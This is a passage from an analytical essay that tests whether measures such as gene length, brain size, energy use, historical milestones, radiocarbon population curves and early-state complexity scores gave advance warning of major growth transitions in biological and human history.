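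Their other evidence is weaker than it looks. They divide the time since LUCA by gene length, as a measure of how much search evolution needed per base pair, and find that this ratio peaks at the threshold. But for anything that grows exponentially, time divided by size peaks when the size reaches e (about 2.72) times its starting value. For genes that start at 554 base pairs, that is about 1,500. The only evidence here is that this number matches the length at which proteins stop growing, and the starting value of 554 is an estimate from living species.

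Living prokaryotes don't fit the idea of a wall very well either. *Plant Proteins Are Smaller Because They Are Encoded by Fewer Exons* puts their average protein length below 350 amino acids, and *Protein length distribution is remarkably uniform across the tree of life* gives medians of 270 for bacteria and 242 for archaea. Something seems to have kept their average protein length well below 500. Gene length is also an unreliable measure of complexity, though Muro and colleagues recommend it. *Genic regions of a large salamander genome contain long introns* estimates that axolotl genes are five times as long as human ones.

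### Whether the threshold gave any warning

In the model, the average gene 2.7 billion years ago was about 1,360 base pairs long and growing at the same rate as before. No one could have predicted from that trend that 1,500 base pairs would be a threshold, and the growth rate didn't change when genes reached that length. Protein length did level off, but only at the threshold, so the change was part of the transition and gave no advance notice of it.

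An observer who understood protein folding might have worked out that chains much longer than 500 amino acids would be hard to find, but would then naturally have forecast stagnation. To predict complex cells, the observer would also have needed to foresee introns and probably the merger of two kinds of cell, neither of which could be inferred from gene length. Eukaryotes most likely began when an archaeon took in a bacterium.

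The timing is too uncertain to establish a lead. Muro and colleagues describe their data as a "photo finish" because they reconstruct evolutionary history from species alive today. Their date also depends on LUCA's age. If LUCA lived 4.2 billion years ago, as Moody and colleagues estimate, and genes grew at the same rate, they would have reached the threshold 3.2 billion years ago. That would give a lead of at least 300 million years, but only because the assumed age of LUCA changed.

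### Genomes and the later transitions

No broad genomic measure seems to have changed before humans appeared. Sharov and Gordon concede that their measure shows "no difference between mouse and human", and they attribute the human advantage to the mind. Human and chimpanzee genomes are nearly the same length and differ at only about 1% of the positions that biologists can align.

Even if functional DNA had kept doubling every 340 million years, it would have grown by only 0.4% in the last two million years. The estimates Sharov used for the functional share of a mammal's genome ranged from 5% to 20%, so a change that small would be undetectable. Sharov and Gordon switch to other quantities for recent history. They estimate that brain size doubled about every three million years and that the complexity of civilisation doubles about every 20 years.

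A narrower measure than genome length might have done better, because a few changes to the DNA that controls brain growth could matter a great deal without altering the length of the genome. But an observer would have had to know which changes to count, and the obvious way to find out is to compare humans with chimpanzees, which is possible only after humans have evolved. Genome length could not have foreshadowed farming or industry, because both arrived too quickly to be reflected in it.

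The evidence that genome growth foreshadowed animal brains is stronger but inconclusive. In Sharov's figures, functional DNA grew 25-fold between the first eukaryotes and the first worms. He dates those worms to a billion years ago, some 400 million years before Hanson's date for animal brains. But Juckett dates invertebrates to between 550 and 650 million years ago, which would make the worm genome part of the transition. Sharov's two points are also too far apart to show when the growth between them happened. A genomic metric could therefore cover at most the origin of complex cells, which isn't on Hanson's list, and the arrival of animals, and there isn't good evidence that it changed before either one.

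## Comparing animal brains with economic output

Hanson cautions that the growth of animal brains is "not obviously a growth in world product", but he includes it in his series because it seems to be the relevant growth mode before the human population began to spread. That is a fair description of what came first. However, he also uses brain growth as a data point to help support his claim that each growth mode was over a hundred times faster than the one before, and to produce some of his forecasts for the next transition. Both uses require a way to convert brain size into economic output, and neither fossils nor economic history provides one.

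### How the unit changes the doubling time

If a quantity x doubles every T years, x^k grows by a factor of 2^(kt/T) in t years, so it doubles every T/k years. If an animal's capability rises with the square of its brain volume, each doubling of volume makes it four times as capable, so capability doubles in half the time volume does. If capability rises with the square root, brain volume has to quadruple before capability doubles.

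| Capability rises with | Doubling time | Speed-up to the human mode | Doublings in 550 million years | Date of the next mode |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Square root of brain volume | 68 million years | 304 times | 8 | 2042 |
| Brain volume | 34 million years | 152 times | 16 | 2162 |
| Square of brain volume | 17 million years | 76 times | 32 | 2402 |

The speed-up compares each doubling time with the hunting mode's doubling time of 224,000 years in Hanson's CES model. To date the end of the industrial mode, Hanson assumes that it lasts for as many doublings as the brain mode did. In his sum of exponentials, where world product now doubles about every 15 years, this gives 2162. Eight fewer doublings would make the date 120 years earlier, and 16 more would make it 240 years later. In the CES model, the same changes would move his date of 2072 to the early 1980s or to about 2200.

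The expected speed of the next mode also changes. Hanson calls the CES model's forecast of 1.3 to 2.3 weeks "remarkably precise", but one of the three values behind it, 2.1 weeks, comes from brains. That value would be about one week if capability rose with the square root of brain volume and about four weeks if it rose with the square, so the agreement is partly an accident of measuring brains by volume. Russell's other two trends also give different answers. Relative brain size, which doubled every 50 million years, makes the human mode 223 times as fast, and body weight makes it 313 times as fast.

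Neuron counts in living animals suggest less arbitrary exponents. Among rodents, from mouse to capybara, the number of neurons rises with roughly the 0.59 power of brain weight. Among primates, from marmoset to human, it rises with about the 0.93 power. Neurons in the largest brain would therefore have doubled every 58 million years by the rodent rule and every 36 million by the primate rule. But nobody knows how capability rises with the number of neurons, and no single rule may describe it.

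### Comparisons that survive a change of units

Switching from grams to ounces, or from dollars to bushels of wheat at a fixed price, multiplies every value by the same number and does not change doubling times. Raising a quantity to a power changes all its doubling times by the same factor. In the CES model, world product doubled every 909 years under farming and doubles every 6.3 years under industry, a ratio of 144. The square of world product would double every 455 years and every 3.15 years, which is still a ratio of 144. In the transition from brains to hunters, however, the power applies to only one of the two quantities, brain size or world product, so the ratio can take almost any value.

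We can be much more confident that growth sped up than about how much it sped up. To cancel a 152-fold speed-up, capability would have to rise with the 152nd power of brain volume, which would make an animal with a 1% larger brain four and a half times as capable. So the human population almost certainly grew much faster than animal capability had. But without a reliable estimate of the speed-up, we can't support the claim that each growth mode was faster than the last by a similar factor, and Hanson's forecasts depend on that claim.

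Hominin brains grew about twenty times as fast as the largest brains had before. This upturn also remains if brain volume is raised to any power, because doing so multiplies both growth rates by the same factor and leaves their ratio unchanged.

Comparing farming with industry is also difficult, because DeLong's output series tracks only population until 1820 and includes rising wealth only afterwards. But people and production existed both before and after the Industrial Revolution, so the result can be checked in either unit. At its fastest, population doubled about every 33 years, which is still 27 times as fast as under farming. World product, with a doubling time of 15 years, grew about 60 times as fast as under farming. The arrival of humans can't be checked this way, because no economy existed before it and brain size stopped tracking growth some time after it.

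Putting a metric on a logarithmic scale distorts its growth more than raising it to a power does. The Kardashev index ranks civilisations by how much power they use, and it rises by one for each ten-billion-fold increase. *Physical AI* (2026) cites an estimate of 0.73 for humanity, which would need about 500 times as much power to reach 1. Doubling power use adds about 0.03 to the index from any starting point. Steady exponential growth in power use therefore makes the index rise in a straight line, so the index has no constant doubling time.

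### Energy as a common scale

One way around the conversion problem is to find a quantity that animals and economies share. The astrophysicist Eric Chaisson proposes energy rate density, the power flowing through a system divided by its mass:

Φ = P / m

A 65 kg adult who eats 2,800 kilocalories a day uses about 136 watts, or about 2 watts per kilogram. *Energy Flows in Low-entropy Complex Systems* (Chaisson, 2015) gives 0.0002 watts per kilogram for the Sun, 20 for a human brain, 50 for modern society and up to 3,000 for machines such as jet aircraft. Chaisson treats higher values as a sign of greater complexity.

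Chaisson (2014), in *The Natural Science Underlying Big History*, rejects genome size and gene counts as scales because they rank species badly. But his own measure, power per kilogram, gives a jet 150 times the value of a human brain. It also puts birds (7.8 watts per kilogram on average) above mammals (5.6), and humans below the average mammal. Chaisson acknowledges outliers and says the overall upward trend matters more than the exact values.

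The biological part of the trend is disputed. *Life's Energy and Information* re-examines the metabolic estimates and finds no evidence of a systematic, large-scale change in energy use per unit of mass during biological evolution. Even if Chaisson's figures were right, the trend would have been a poor predictor of the rise of humans. By his estimates, flying birds reached about 10 watts per kilogram 125 million years ago, while hunter-gatherers used about 4. Human societies matched birds only when they took up farming.

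Another problem is that the figure for modern society, 50 watts per kilogram, counts only the mass of human bodies. Sharing 19 trillion watts among 7.3 billion people gives about 2,600 watts each, which at 50 watts per kilogram implies a mass of about 52 kg per person. This leaves out the buildings, vehicles and machines that use most of the energy, even though Chaisson divides a jet's power by the mass of the jet. Energy per person is a more natural measure for societies, and *Practical Applications of Cosmology to Human Society* (Chaisson 2014) gives rough figures for it. The last column below gives the doubling time implied by each pair of neighbouring rows.

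| Group | Appeared (years ago) | Kilocalories per person per day | Doubling time since the row above |
|---|---|---|---|
| Australopithecines | 3 million | 2,000 | |
| Hunter-gatherers | 300,000 | 4,000 | 2.7 million years |
| Farmers | 10,000 | 12,000 | 180,000 years |
| Early industrial societies | 200 | 35,000 | 6,300 years |
| World average today | 0 | 55,000 | 310 years |

Unlike brains and world product combined, this series keeps one unit throughout and still speeds up at every step. But it misses most of the growth in the farming era, because farmers mainly used extra food to support more people. Population doubled about every 900 years, while energy per person took 6,300 years to double. Each row also starts when a new way of life began, so five points can't show whether energy use was already rising beforehand. The series also shares a flaw that *Physical AI* finds in the Kardashev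 index, since the amount of power a civilisation uses doesn't show what that energy enables it to do.

The historian and archaeologist Ian Morris tried to cover more than energy in *The Measure of Civilization* (2013). His social development index adds four scores: energy capture (the energy each person uses, including food, fuel and raw materials), the size of the largest city, war-making capacity and information technology. The highest level reached anywhere in 2000 earns 250 points on each measure. For energy, that level is 230,000 kilocalories per person per day, so a society using 4,000 kilocalories scores about 4.3.

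The choice of equal weights affects the growth rate of the total. Setting the scale by modern levels is a bigger problem for anyone looking for early signs. Information technology scored well under one point in 1700, after two and a half centuries of printing in Europe. Its score could have doubled several times without visibly changing the total, so the index would have hidden a small, fast-growing part of society.

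### An estimate for civilisation's complexity

Sharov and Gordon handle the break between biology and history differently, by changing what they measure whenever a new way of storing information appears.

| Quantity | Doubling time |
|---|---|
| Functional DNA | 376 million years |
| Brain size in hominids | 3.2 million years |
| Characters in written Chinese | 825 years |
| Patents | 25 years |
| Scientific publications, 1900 to 1960 | 15 years |

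They conclude from the last two rows that the complexity of civilisation doubles every 15 to 25 years. As a check, they project the growth in publications backwards and find that science should have begun around 1710, in Newton's lifetime.

The numbers are rough. Chinese had about 2,500 characters 3,200 years ago and has about 47,000 now. That is 4.2 doublings, or one about every 760 years, not 825. Hardly any reader uses most of those 47,000 characters. Other measures of science would have given different doubling times. Hanson quotes figures from Price in which important discoveries doubled every 20 years and the number of American engineers every 10.

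The more serious objection is that all the acceleration in the table comes from switching quantities. There is no standard for converting base pairs into grams of brain or published papers, so the ratios between the rows have the same weakness as the ratio between brains and hunters. Growth within each row is steady, and an observer following any one of them would have seen no sign that a faster one was coming. Sharov and Gordon expect civilisation's doubling time to stay constant, as they believe the genome's did for billions of years.

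### Complexity from the spacing of milestones

Another approach starts with a list of the most important events in history and measures how closely they follow one another. The physicist and forecaster Theodore Modis compiled 28 milestones from 13 sources, running from the Big Bang to the Internet. Modis (2024), in *Links between Entropy, Complexity, and the Technological Singularity*, defines a milestone's importance as the complexity it added multiplied by the time until the next one. He then assumes that all the milestones are equally important, which gives

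ΔC = I / ΔT

where ΔC is the added complexity, ΔT is the gap before the next milestone and I is the same for every milestone. If I is 1, complexity is simply one divided by a number of years. The wheel and writing came 2,470 years before the next milestone, Greek democracy, so they added 1/2,470. The Industrial Revolution came 123 years before the cluster of modern physics, electricity and cars, so it added 1/123, or 20 times as much.

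The calculation is circular because Modis never measures complexity separately from the dates. If a historian added one more milestone halfway between the Industrial Revolution and modern physics, the calculated complexity of the Industrial Revolution would double. Modis had expected the next milestone after the Internet, which he dates to 1995, to come in 2033. But Modis (2025), in *Complexity in the Wake of Artificial Intelligence*, counts the arrival of AI in 2023 as a milestone. This shortened the gap from 38 years to 28 and raised the Internet's calculated complexity by about a third. Because a milestone has no value until the next one arrives, the measure can serve as a leading indicator only by extrapolation.

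Milestones may seem to crowd together in recent times because of how people remember history. *New Millennium AI and the Convergence of History* suggests that people and history books give equal space to periods that double in length the further back they go. A historian following this rule might list events from 100, 200, 400, 800 and 1,600 years ago. Toward the present, the gaps between events would halve each time and complexity would double, even if important events had happened at a constant rate. Modis's list is very similar. From the first stone tools, 2.2 million years ago, to modern physics, each milestone is on average about 2.2 times as far in the past as the one after it.

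Modis grants that fading memory "would suffice to explain the exponential pattern". He replies that the greatest events are unlikely to be forgotten, and that his forecasts depend mostly on the six milestones since the Renaissance, a period too short for much forgetting. This reasonably defends the recent dates, but it means the forecasts depend mostly on about five gaps between milestones.

The older dates are uncertain. Modis's 2024 list puts the invention of agriculture 19,200 years ago and techniques for starting fire 11,000 years ago, while another paper that uses the same series reverses the two dates. His 2025 paper moves the domestication of fire from 325,000 to 700,000 years ago. It also draws on a new pool of 128 events, including 25 from ChatGPT that Modis checked and edited.

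### The same milestones on different curves

The inventor Ray Kurzweil used Modis's milestones as evidence that change is accelerating towards a technological singularity. Modis reads them as evidence of a coming slowdown. He fits the complexity of successive milestones with the growth rate of a logistic curve, an S-shaped curve that rises slowly, then quickly, then levels off:

ΔC(n) = Mα / [(1 + e^(−α(n − n₀))) × (1 + e^(α(n − n₀)))]

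Here n is the milestone's number, n₀ is the position of the peak, α sets the steepness and M is the total complexity that will ever accumulate. Well before the peak, the formula is almost the same as Mα × e^(α(n − n₀)), an ordinary exponential. The two curves separate only near the peak, so both fit nearly all the milestones. In Modis's 2024 comparison, only the latest value clearly favoured the logistic, but the two curves gave completely different forecasts.

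| Milestone | Logistic forecast | Exponential forecast |
|---|---|---|
| 29th | 2033 | 2009 |
| 30th | 2078 | 2015 |
| 31st | 2146 | 2018 |
| 32nd | 2270 | 2020 |
| 33rd | 2515 | 2021 |

Modis argued that the exponential curve had failed because it predicted five new milestones by 2021 and he saw none. This is evidence against the curve if one accepts his judgement of what counts as a milestone. AI then arrived ten years earlier than the logistic curve predicted and 14 years later than the exponential predicted. After refitting the logistic curve to include AI, he expects the next comparable milestone around 2050 to 2052, and longer gaps after that.

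Modis expects a peak because he argues, from physics, that complexity in general rises and then falls. When cream mixes into coffee, for example, the pattern is simple at first, intricate halfway through and simple again at the end. But the coffee cup is a closed system, and Modis describes the history covered by his milestones as an open one. Energy keeps arriving from the Sun, so the analogy gives no reason to place the peak in this century.

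Fisher and Severini (2025) object more broadly in *Making AI Inevitable* that "the model assumes what it tries to explain". A logistic curve always levels off, so fitting one cannot show that history will. They also note that in 2005 Modis fitted an S-curve to Internet adoption and expected it to settle at around 72%, but about 92% of Americans now use the Internet. Modis had presented that forecast as tentative, but a ceiling on complexity is probably harder to forecast because complexity, unlike a percentage, has no known maximum.

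A hyperbola fits the milestones as well. Bellina, De Marzo and Loreto (2024), in *Modelling Singularities in Macroevolution*, treat each milestone as a new combination of earlier ones, so that every addition makes further combinations possible. In their fit, each milestone raises the rate at which new ones arrive by 67%. For the Modis and Kurzweil series this leads to

milestones per year = 2.054 / (2029 − t)

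where t is the calendar year. The rate becomes infinite in 2029, or in 2027 for a similar list by other authors. Bellina and colleagues warn against taking such dates seriously. Milestones come one at a time, and when they model them that way the number never becomes infinite. They also say that the fitted values cannot support long-term predictions. For 2026, the formula gives about one milestone every year and a half. Modis counts a single milestone since 1995, but a historian with a lower bar could easily find enough events to keep up with the curve.

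## Archaeological evidence from before farming and early states

People began farming independently in at least a dozen places, thousands of years apart, according to Washington University in St. Louis' *On the origins of agriculture, researchers uncover new clues* (2018), though Modis's milestones give the invention of agriculture a single date. These repeated starts make farming the easiest transition on Hanson's list for testing whether a metric foreshadowed it. Such a metric should have changed beforehand in most of those places, and should usually not have changed in the same way where people kept foraging.

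### Counting people by counting dates

Archaeologists use radiocarbon dates to estimate the size of populations before farming, because there are no censuses from that time. Living things absorb a radioactive form of carbon that decays at a known rate after they die, so a laboratory can estimate the age of charcoal, bone or seeds from how much is left. More people leave more hearths and food waste, so if a region has twice as many dated remains from one millennium as from the one before, its population may have doubled.

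To turn radiocarbon dates into a population curve, researchers first convert each laboratory reading into calendar years using a calibration curve, which corrects for past changes in the amount of radioactive carbon in the air. This gives a range of possible years, some more likely than others. They then add up the probabilities for all the dates to produce a summed probability distribution, whose height at any year shows relative population but not absolute numbers.

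Older remains have had longer to rot or wash away, so researchers also correct for loss. Zahid, Robinson and Kelly (2016), in *Agriculture, population growth, and statistical analysis of the radiocarbon record*, divide the curve at each date by

N(t) = 5.73 × 10⁶ × (t + 2,176)^(−1.39)

where t is the number of years before the present. With this correction, a date from 13,000 years ago counts for about 2.4 times as much as one from 6,000 years ago.

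Other biases are harder to remove. Quirks in the calibration curve create false spikes that can last a few hundred years. Shell heaps and caves preserve remains unusually well. Archaeologists also prefer to dig and date some periods over others. Weitzel and Codding (2016) note in *Population growth as a driver of initial domestication in Eastern North America* that nobody had yet proposed a way to correct for this. The curve of radiocarbon dates also rises in the same way whether people had more children or moved in from elsewhere.

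Other evidence suggests that the curves do roughly follow population. *The Neolithic Demographic Transition in Europe* (Downey, Bocaege and colleagues, 2014) found a significant correlation between the curves and the share of immature skeletons in European cemeteries, which rises when women have more children. Pollen can also be used to check the curves, because forests grow back over abandoned fields. *Population discontinuity in the Paris Basin* reports regrowth there between 2900 and 2500 BC and links it to a population collapse.

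### Foragers who grew as fast as farmers

Zahid and colleagues used 7,900 dates from Wyoming and Colorado, where people lived by foraging. Between 13,000 and 6,000 years ago, the curve built from these dates rose by 0.041% a year, enough to double the population every 1,700 years. Published growth rates were about the same for Australia and for European societies that were farming or taking up farming.

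This is hard to reconcile with a sharp change of growth mode at the start of farming. These foragers were growing more than 100 times as fast as Hanson's hunting mode and about half as fast as his farming mode. But growth cannot always have been this fast. If the population had grown by 0.04% a year to reach a billion in 1800, there would have been only a handful of people about 50,000 years ago, and there were certainly more. Growth therefore probably sped up at some point before anyone farmed. Zahid and colleagues suspect that the global climate or human biology determined the growth rate after that.

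One weakness of the comparison is that people had reached the Americas fairly recently, so the early part of the curve may show them filling empty land. Australia suggests that this isn't the whole explanation, because people had settled it tens of thousands of years earlier. Tallavaara and Jørgensen (2020), in *Why are population growth rate estimates of past and present hunter–gatherers*, point out that growth rates estimated from archaeological evidence are orders of magnitude lower than those of recent hunter-gatherers. They argue that radiocarbon curves are too coarse to show how forager populations rose and fell. If so, the 0.04% rate may be an average over many booms and crashes.

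Averaging may also explain why Downey and colleagues, using the same kind of data, found faster growth in Europe after farming arrived. *Explaining population booms and busts in Mid-Holocene Europe* reports that a region's population typically boomed after the first farmers arrived, then declined within a few hundred years. Farming could have raised growth sharply for a few centuries but made little difference over several thousand years. *Agentic processes in cultural evolution* similarly concludes that farming's explosive potential is hard to detect until the middle of the Holocene, the warm period that began 11,700 years ago.

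An observer at the time would have found it very hard to see a change in the growth rate. In Wyoming and Colorado, the curve stayed within a factor of 1.5 of its long-term trend about 90% of the time. If farming had doubled growth from 0.04% to 0.08% a year, the population would have taken about 1,000 years to climb 50% above the old trend, and until then the change would have looked like an ordinary fluctuation. The cause could have been just as hard to see, since Zahid and colleagues calculate that a rise from 4.11 to 4.15 births per woman is enough to double the growth rate.

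In two places where the change is better dated, population growth sped up after farming began. *A Bayesian approach for fitting and comparing demographic growth models* dates the speed-up on the Japanese island of Kyushu to about 100 years after the earliest evidence of rice farming. For northern China, *Millets, dogs, pigs and permanent settlement* (Stevens, Zhuang and Fuller, 2024) dates the domestication of millet to between 8300 and 4300 BC, but finds considerable population growth only from 5000 BC.

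*Sedentism and plant cultivation in northeast China emerged during affluent conditions* reports that permanent settlement and cultivation began together in that region, but villages reached as many as 40 houses while domestication was still progressing slowly. Village size would have been a better measure to watch than population growth, though it would only have revealed a change already under way.

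### Population density before domestication

The population level could still have been a warning sign. As *Spread of the cycles* explains, early farming often returned fewer calories for the effort than foraging. But in a crowded area each extra forager finds less food, while early farmers had plenty of land to clear. Above some critical density, people therefore get more food for their effort if they farm a little alongside foraging.

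Weitzel and Codding tested a related idea in eastern North America, where people domesticated squash about 5,000 years ago, followed by sunflower, marsh elder and a relative of quinoa. Population should have been high and rising beforehand if crowding drove domestication, but low and stable if people domesticated plants by experimenting in times of plenty. They used 3,750 dates from an ellipse around the seven sites with the earliest domesticated plants. They also counted the dated sites in each century as a partial check.

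Population roughly doubled between about 6,900 and 5,200 years ago, growing significantly between 6,400 and 5,500 years ago. By the time squash was domesticated, it was higher than ever before. Site counts show a similar rise, which supports the crowding explanation, although Weitzel and Codding acknowledge that they have no direct evidence that food was scarce.

The rise is less impressive as a warning of domestication. Zahid and colleagues consider a doubling in 1,700 years normal for most of the last 12,000 years. Population also rose significantly between 10,400 and 9,100 years ago, and no domestication followed. After people first domesticated squash, the next significant rise began 1,600 years later. The pattern also doesn't hold everywhere. Weitzel and Codding note that northern China and the tropical lowlands of Central and South America show no evidence of high or rising populations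 before domestication. They think domestication depends on the balance between people and food, which a fall in the food supply can upset without any population growth.

In 2018 Kavanagh and colleagues reached what looks like the opposite conclusion, that conditions favoured rising population density in every known centre where farming began. Indo-European.eu reprints their main findings in *Improving environmental conditions favoured higher local population density, which favoured domestication*. Kavanagh's team modelled how population density in 220 recent foraging societies depended on factors such as environmental productivity, how far people moved between camps and whether they owned land. The model accounted for 77% of the variation in density. They then combined it with past climates to estimate densities from 21,000 to 4,000 years ago.

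The two results are compatible because Kavanagh and colleagues estimated potential density, meaning the number of foragers an area could probably have supported. Actual populations in northern China may have stayed low even as the potential rose. But potential density rose in many places at once as the ice age ended. The number of map squares where it exceeded the average for recent foragers rose from 3,027 to 4,673 over the period. The rise in all twelve centres is therefore weak evidence that potential density gives useful warning of domestication, unless we know how often it rose without domestication following.

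The studies also disagree about why density mattered. Weitzel and Codding favour shortage, while Kavanagh and colleagues favour surplus, arguing that larger groups in good conditions had more potential inventors and more freedom to experiment. Both could be right, because growing groups in rich areas may have pushed others onto poorer land where they had to farm. *Unravelling domestication* questions whether any single cause fits every case. Density was probably a useful indicator under either explanation, but neither study identifies a level at which farming should have been expected.

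### Size and record-keeping in early states

Early states offer many more cases than Hanson's transitions for checking which quantity changed first, though his list does not include them. *Scale and information-processing thresholds in Holocene social evolution* (Shin, Price and colleagues, 2020) uses Seshat, a database that codes historical and archaeological evidence about past societies century by century. Its sample covers 285 polities, from villages to empires, in 30 regions.

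An earlier team led by Peter Turchin had condensed 51 of Seshat's variables into nine scores. Shin and colleagues took over its principal component analysis, which finds the weighted sum of the scores that captures the most variation, then a second sum that is uncorrelated with the first. The first component captures 77% of the variation. All nine scores raise it, so it works as a measure of overall complexity. The second captures only 6%, but its weights divide the scores into two groups:

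| Score | Weight in the second component |
|---|---|
| Territory | −0.35 |
| Population of the capital | −0.27 |
| Population of the polity | −0.25 |
| Levels of hierarchy | −0.15 |
| Government | 0.09 |
| Infrastructure | 0.12 |
| Texts | 0.24 |
| Money | 0.28 |
| Writing | 0.31 |

The second component falls when a polity's size grows faster than its ability to handle information, and rises when the reverse happens. Shin and colleagues sorted 414 data points by overall complexity and averaged the second component within overlapping windows. The average fell until overall complexity reached about −2.5, which they call the Scale Threshold. It then rose until about −0.5, which they call the Information Threshold, and fell again after that. Size therefore grew faster at first, then writing, texts and money did, and then size did again.

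Upper Egypt was near the first threshold around 3600 BC and near the second around 2100 BC. Japan's Kansai region crossed the second much more quickly, rising from −0.57 in AD 400 to 0.20 in AD 500. By AD 600 it had a national treasury and a script modelled on Chinese. Shin and colleagues suggest that poor record-keeping and exchange eventually limit a polity's growth.

The Inca are an awkward case because Cuzco became very large with little of the record-keeping that was supposed to make this possible. It had passed the Information Threshold by AD 1500 with a score of −2.26 on the second component. The Inca did keep records on knotted cords called quipu. Shin and colleagues describe the thresholds as "elastic and porous", which allows for exceptions but also makes the idea harder to test. Their sample leaves out the Maya and the Aztecs, so it is little help in judging how unusual the Inca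 were.

The final phase may also be partly an artefact of the scoring. A society that already has the highest possible score for writing can only improve on other measures, such as territory. Shin and colleagues accept that such a ceiling might explain why the most complex polities look alike, and it could also explain why size increases in the final phase. They identified both thresholds by inspecting graphs of the whole dataset, and did not test whether they predict anything in polities outside it.

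Researchers also dispute how Seshat's users treat missing evidence. In 2019, Harvey Whitehouse, Turchin and colleagues used the database to argue in *Nature* that complex societies came before belief in moralising gods. Critics showed that the result depended on coding such beliefs as absent where evidence was missing, and the authors retracted the paper in 2021. The data that Shin and colleagues used fill gaps with multiple imputation, which estimates each missing value several times from the known values. This is better, but it can't fully compensate if one kind of evidence survives better than another. For example, town walls outlast writing on bark or cloth, which alone could make size seem to grow before writing appears.

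*The two types of society* largely replicated earlier findings with a different statistical method, but it used the same 51 variables, so it does not check how the data were coded. There are few independent datasets to compare. *Cliodynamics in indexed scientific literature (2003–2026)*, a review of mathematical research on history, includes eight quantitative studies of social complexity, and six of them use Seshat.

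Even with perfect coding, polity size is a poor guide to growth. If ten villages of 1,000 people unite, they form a polity of 10,000, but the total population stays the same. Shin and colleagues' results suggest that polity size could foreshadow writing and money, but they don't show that it foreshadowed faster growth in human population or output.

### Early-warning signals

Another approach ignores levels and growth rates and looks at how quickly a system recovers from shocks. Evers, Borsboom and colleagues (2024), in *Early warning signals of complex critical transitions in deterministic dynamics*, explain that many systems recover more slowly as they approach a tipping point. A simple model shows how this might be visible in a population curve:

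x(t + 1) = φ × x(t) + shock

Here x is the population's distance from its normal level and φ is the share of a disturbance that remains after one period. In this model φ is also the autocorrelation, the correlation between one value and the next. The variance of x is the variance of the shocks divided by (1 − φ²). If φ rises from 0.5 to 0.9, the variance of x roughly quadruples, even though the shocks are no larger. Variance and autocorrelation rising together can therefore be a sign that recovery is slowing.

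Sean Downey, Randall Haas and Stephen Shennan looked for rising variance and autocorrelation in radiocarbon curves from Europe between 8,000 and 4,000 years ago, when early farming populations repeatedly boomed and collapsed. Their abstract, reprinted in *Statistical study offers evidence of warning signs before Neolithic community collapse* (2016), reports both signs before collapse in seven of nine regions. Their simulations suggest that sampling, calibration and the loss of old material are unlikely to explain the pattern.

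The amount of warning varied a lot, even within one region. In the Paris Basin, population collapsed about 6,225 years ago, and IFLScience reports warning signs about 575 and 75 years earlier.

A more basic problem is that the researchers examined regions that had already collapsed. *Early Warning Signals and the Prosecutor's Fallacy* (Boettiger and Hastings, 2012) showed how this can mislead. Boettiger and Hastings simulated a population that normally returns to a stable size but dies out if it falls below a threshold. The model's parameters stayed constant, so no tipping point was approaching. Even so, 266 simulated populations collapsed by chance. Just before collapsing, these populations were more likely to show rising variance and autocorrelation than a random sample of runs.

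This happens because a stable population can collapse only through an unusual run of bad luck. Several falls in a row make successive values more alike and carry the population further from its normal level, which raises both measures. Picking out the collapses afterwards therefore selects for the supposed warning signs. The simulations by Downey, Haas and Shennan address errors in the dates, not this selection problem. Spielmann, Peeples and colleagues (2016) looked for signals before two upheavals in the US Southwest in *Early Warning Signals of Social Transformation*, and their study has the same selection problem.

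A fair test would also count warning signals in regions that did not collapse. Suppose nine regions out of 100 collapse and seven of them show warning signals. If a fifth of the other 91 regions show the same signals, there will be about 18 false alarms, and only 28% of the warnings will be correct. Boettiger and Hastings recommend repeated experiments, which ecologists can run on lakes or laboratory populations but archaeologists cannot run on past societies. Boettiger and Hastings also found that fitting an explicit model of an approaching tipping point produced no false alarms in the 266 collapses, though they caution that this method may not be immune to the problem.

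Even a reliable signal of this kind would show only that the present state was becoming fragile, not whether collapse, a new way of life or faster growth would follow. A faster growth mode can also start as a small part of an otherwise stable economy, and the rest would then recover from bad years as quickly as before. If the change depends on a chance event, *No early warning signals for stochastic transitions* (2013) suggests that any signal must be about as brief as the event.

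Slower recovery might still have preceded farming. *Spread of the cycles* treats the start of farming as a tipping point that foragers reached at a critical density. Near that point, small experiments with farming should have taken longer and longer to die out. An observer who tracked how long people kept up their first plots might have noticed this, but a radiocarbon-based population curve would not show it.

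## Historical records from before the Industrial Revolution

Unlike a population curve, written records can show how particular activities grew within an economy. Hanson suggests using them to look for activities that were already doubling every 6 to 15 years before the Industrial Revolution, roughly as fast as the whole economy grew afterwards in his models.

### How a small sector takes over

If a sector makes up a share s of the economy, total growth is a weighted average:

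total growth = s × (growth of the sector) + (1 − s) × (growth of the rest)

The number of years before the sector is as large as everything else is

t = log₂((1 − s) / s) / (1/T₁ − 1/T₂)

where T₁ is the doubling time of the sector and T₂ is that of the rest. The table uses the same speeds as the earlier example, with the sector doubling every 15 years and everything else every 900.

| Sector's starting share | Growth of the whole economy, per year | Years until the sector equals the rest |
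|---|---|---|
| None | 0.077% | Never |
| 0.001% | 0.077% | 253 |
| 0.1% | 0.082% | 152 |
| 1% | 0.12% | 101 |
| 10% | 0.54% | 48 |

An observer wouldn't need to know the sector's size precisely, because a tenfold error in the starting share moves the date by only about 50 years. The doubling time matters much more. A sector that started with 0.1% of the economy and doubled every 30 years would take 309 years to catch up, instead of 152.

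All of this assumes that the sector never slows down. If it instead kept its pace for a century and then grew no faster than the rest of the economy, it would reach about 9% of the economy, and total growth would rise to nearly 0.5% a year before falling back to its starting rate. During that century, its record would look the same as that of a sector that went on to transform the economy.

Hanson accepts that nearly all fast sectors slow down, but he doesn't count the exceptions, and the method's value depends on how rare they are. If one fast sector in a hundred doesn't slow down, 99 of every 100 warnings are false.

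### Whether science was that sector

Hanson's candidates are Derek de Solla Price's counts of journals, important discoveries and American engineers, which doubled every 10 to 20 years. Between 1650 and 1750, journals doubled more slowly, about every 30 years. Hanson notes that the 15-year doubling time in his sum of exponentials matches published papers, while the 6-year doubling time in his CES model suggests some broader kind of scientific activity. A rough match was likely, though, because he had two doubling times to match and several series to choose from. The count of American engineers also can't show what was growing in 1700, because the United States did not yet exist.

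According to Infostory's *The Birth and Growth of Scientific Journals* (2013), Price thought that each scientific advance leads to new ones at a fairly constant rate, so the number of journals grows tenfold every half-century. But Pendlebury reports in *Science's Go-Go Growth* that Price knew such growth was unsustainable and proposed instead an S-shaped curve that flattens as science runs short of people and money.

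An observer in 1750 would also have had very few journals to count. The first two appeared in 1665, and if the number had doubled every 30 years, there would have been only about 14 by 1750. A few closures could have greatly changed the apparent growth rate.

Bornmann and Mutz (2014), in *Growth rates of modern science*, measured early science differently. They took 756 million references from publications that appeared between 1980 and 2012, and sorted them by the year of the work cited. A regression that looks for changes in the growth rate found three periods of growth:

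| Period | Growth per year | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
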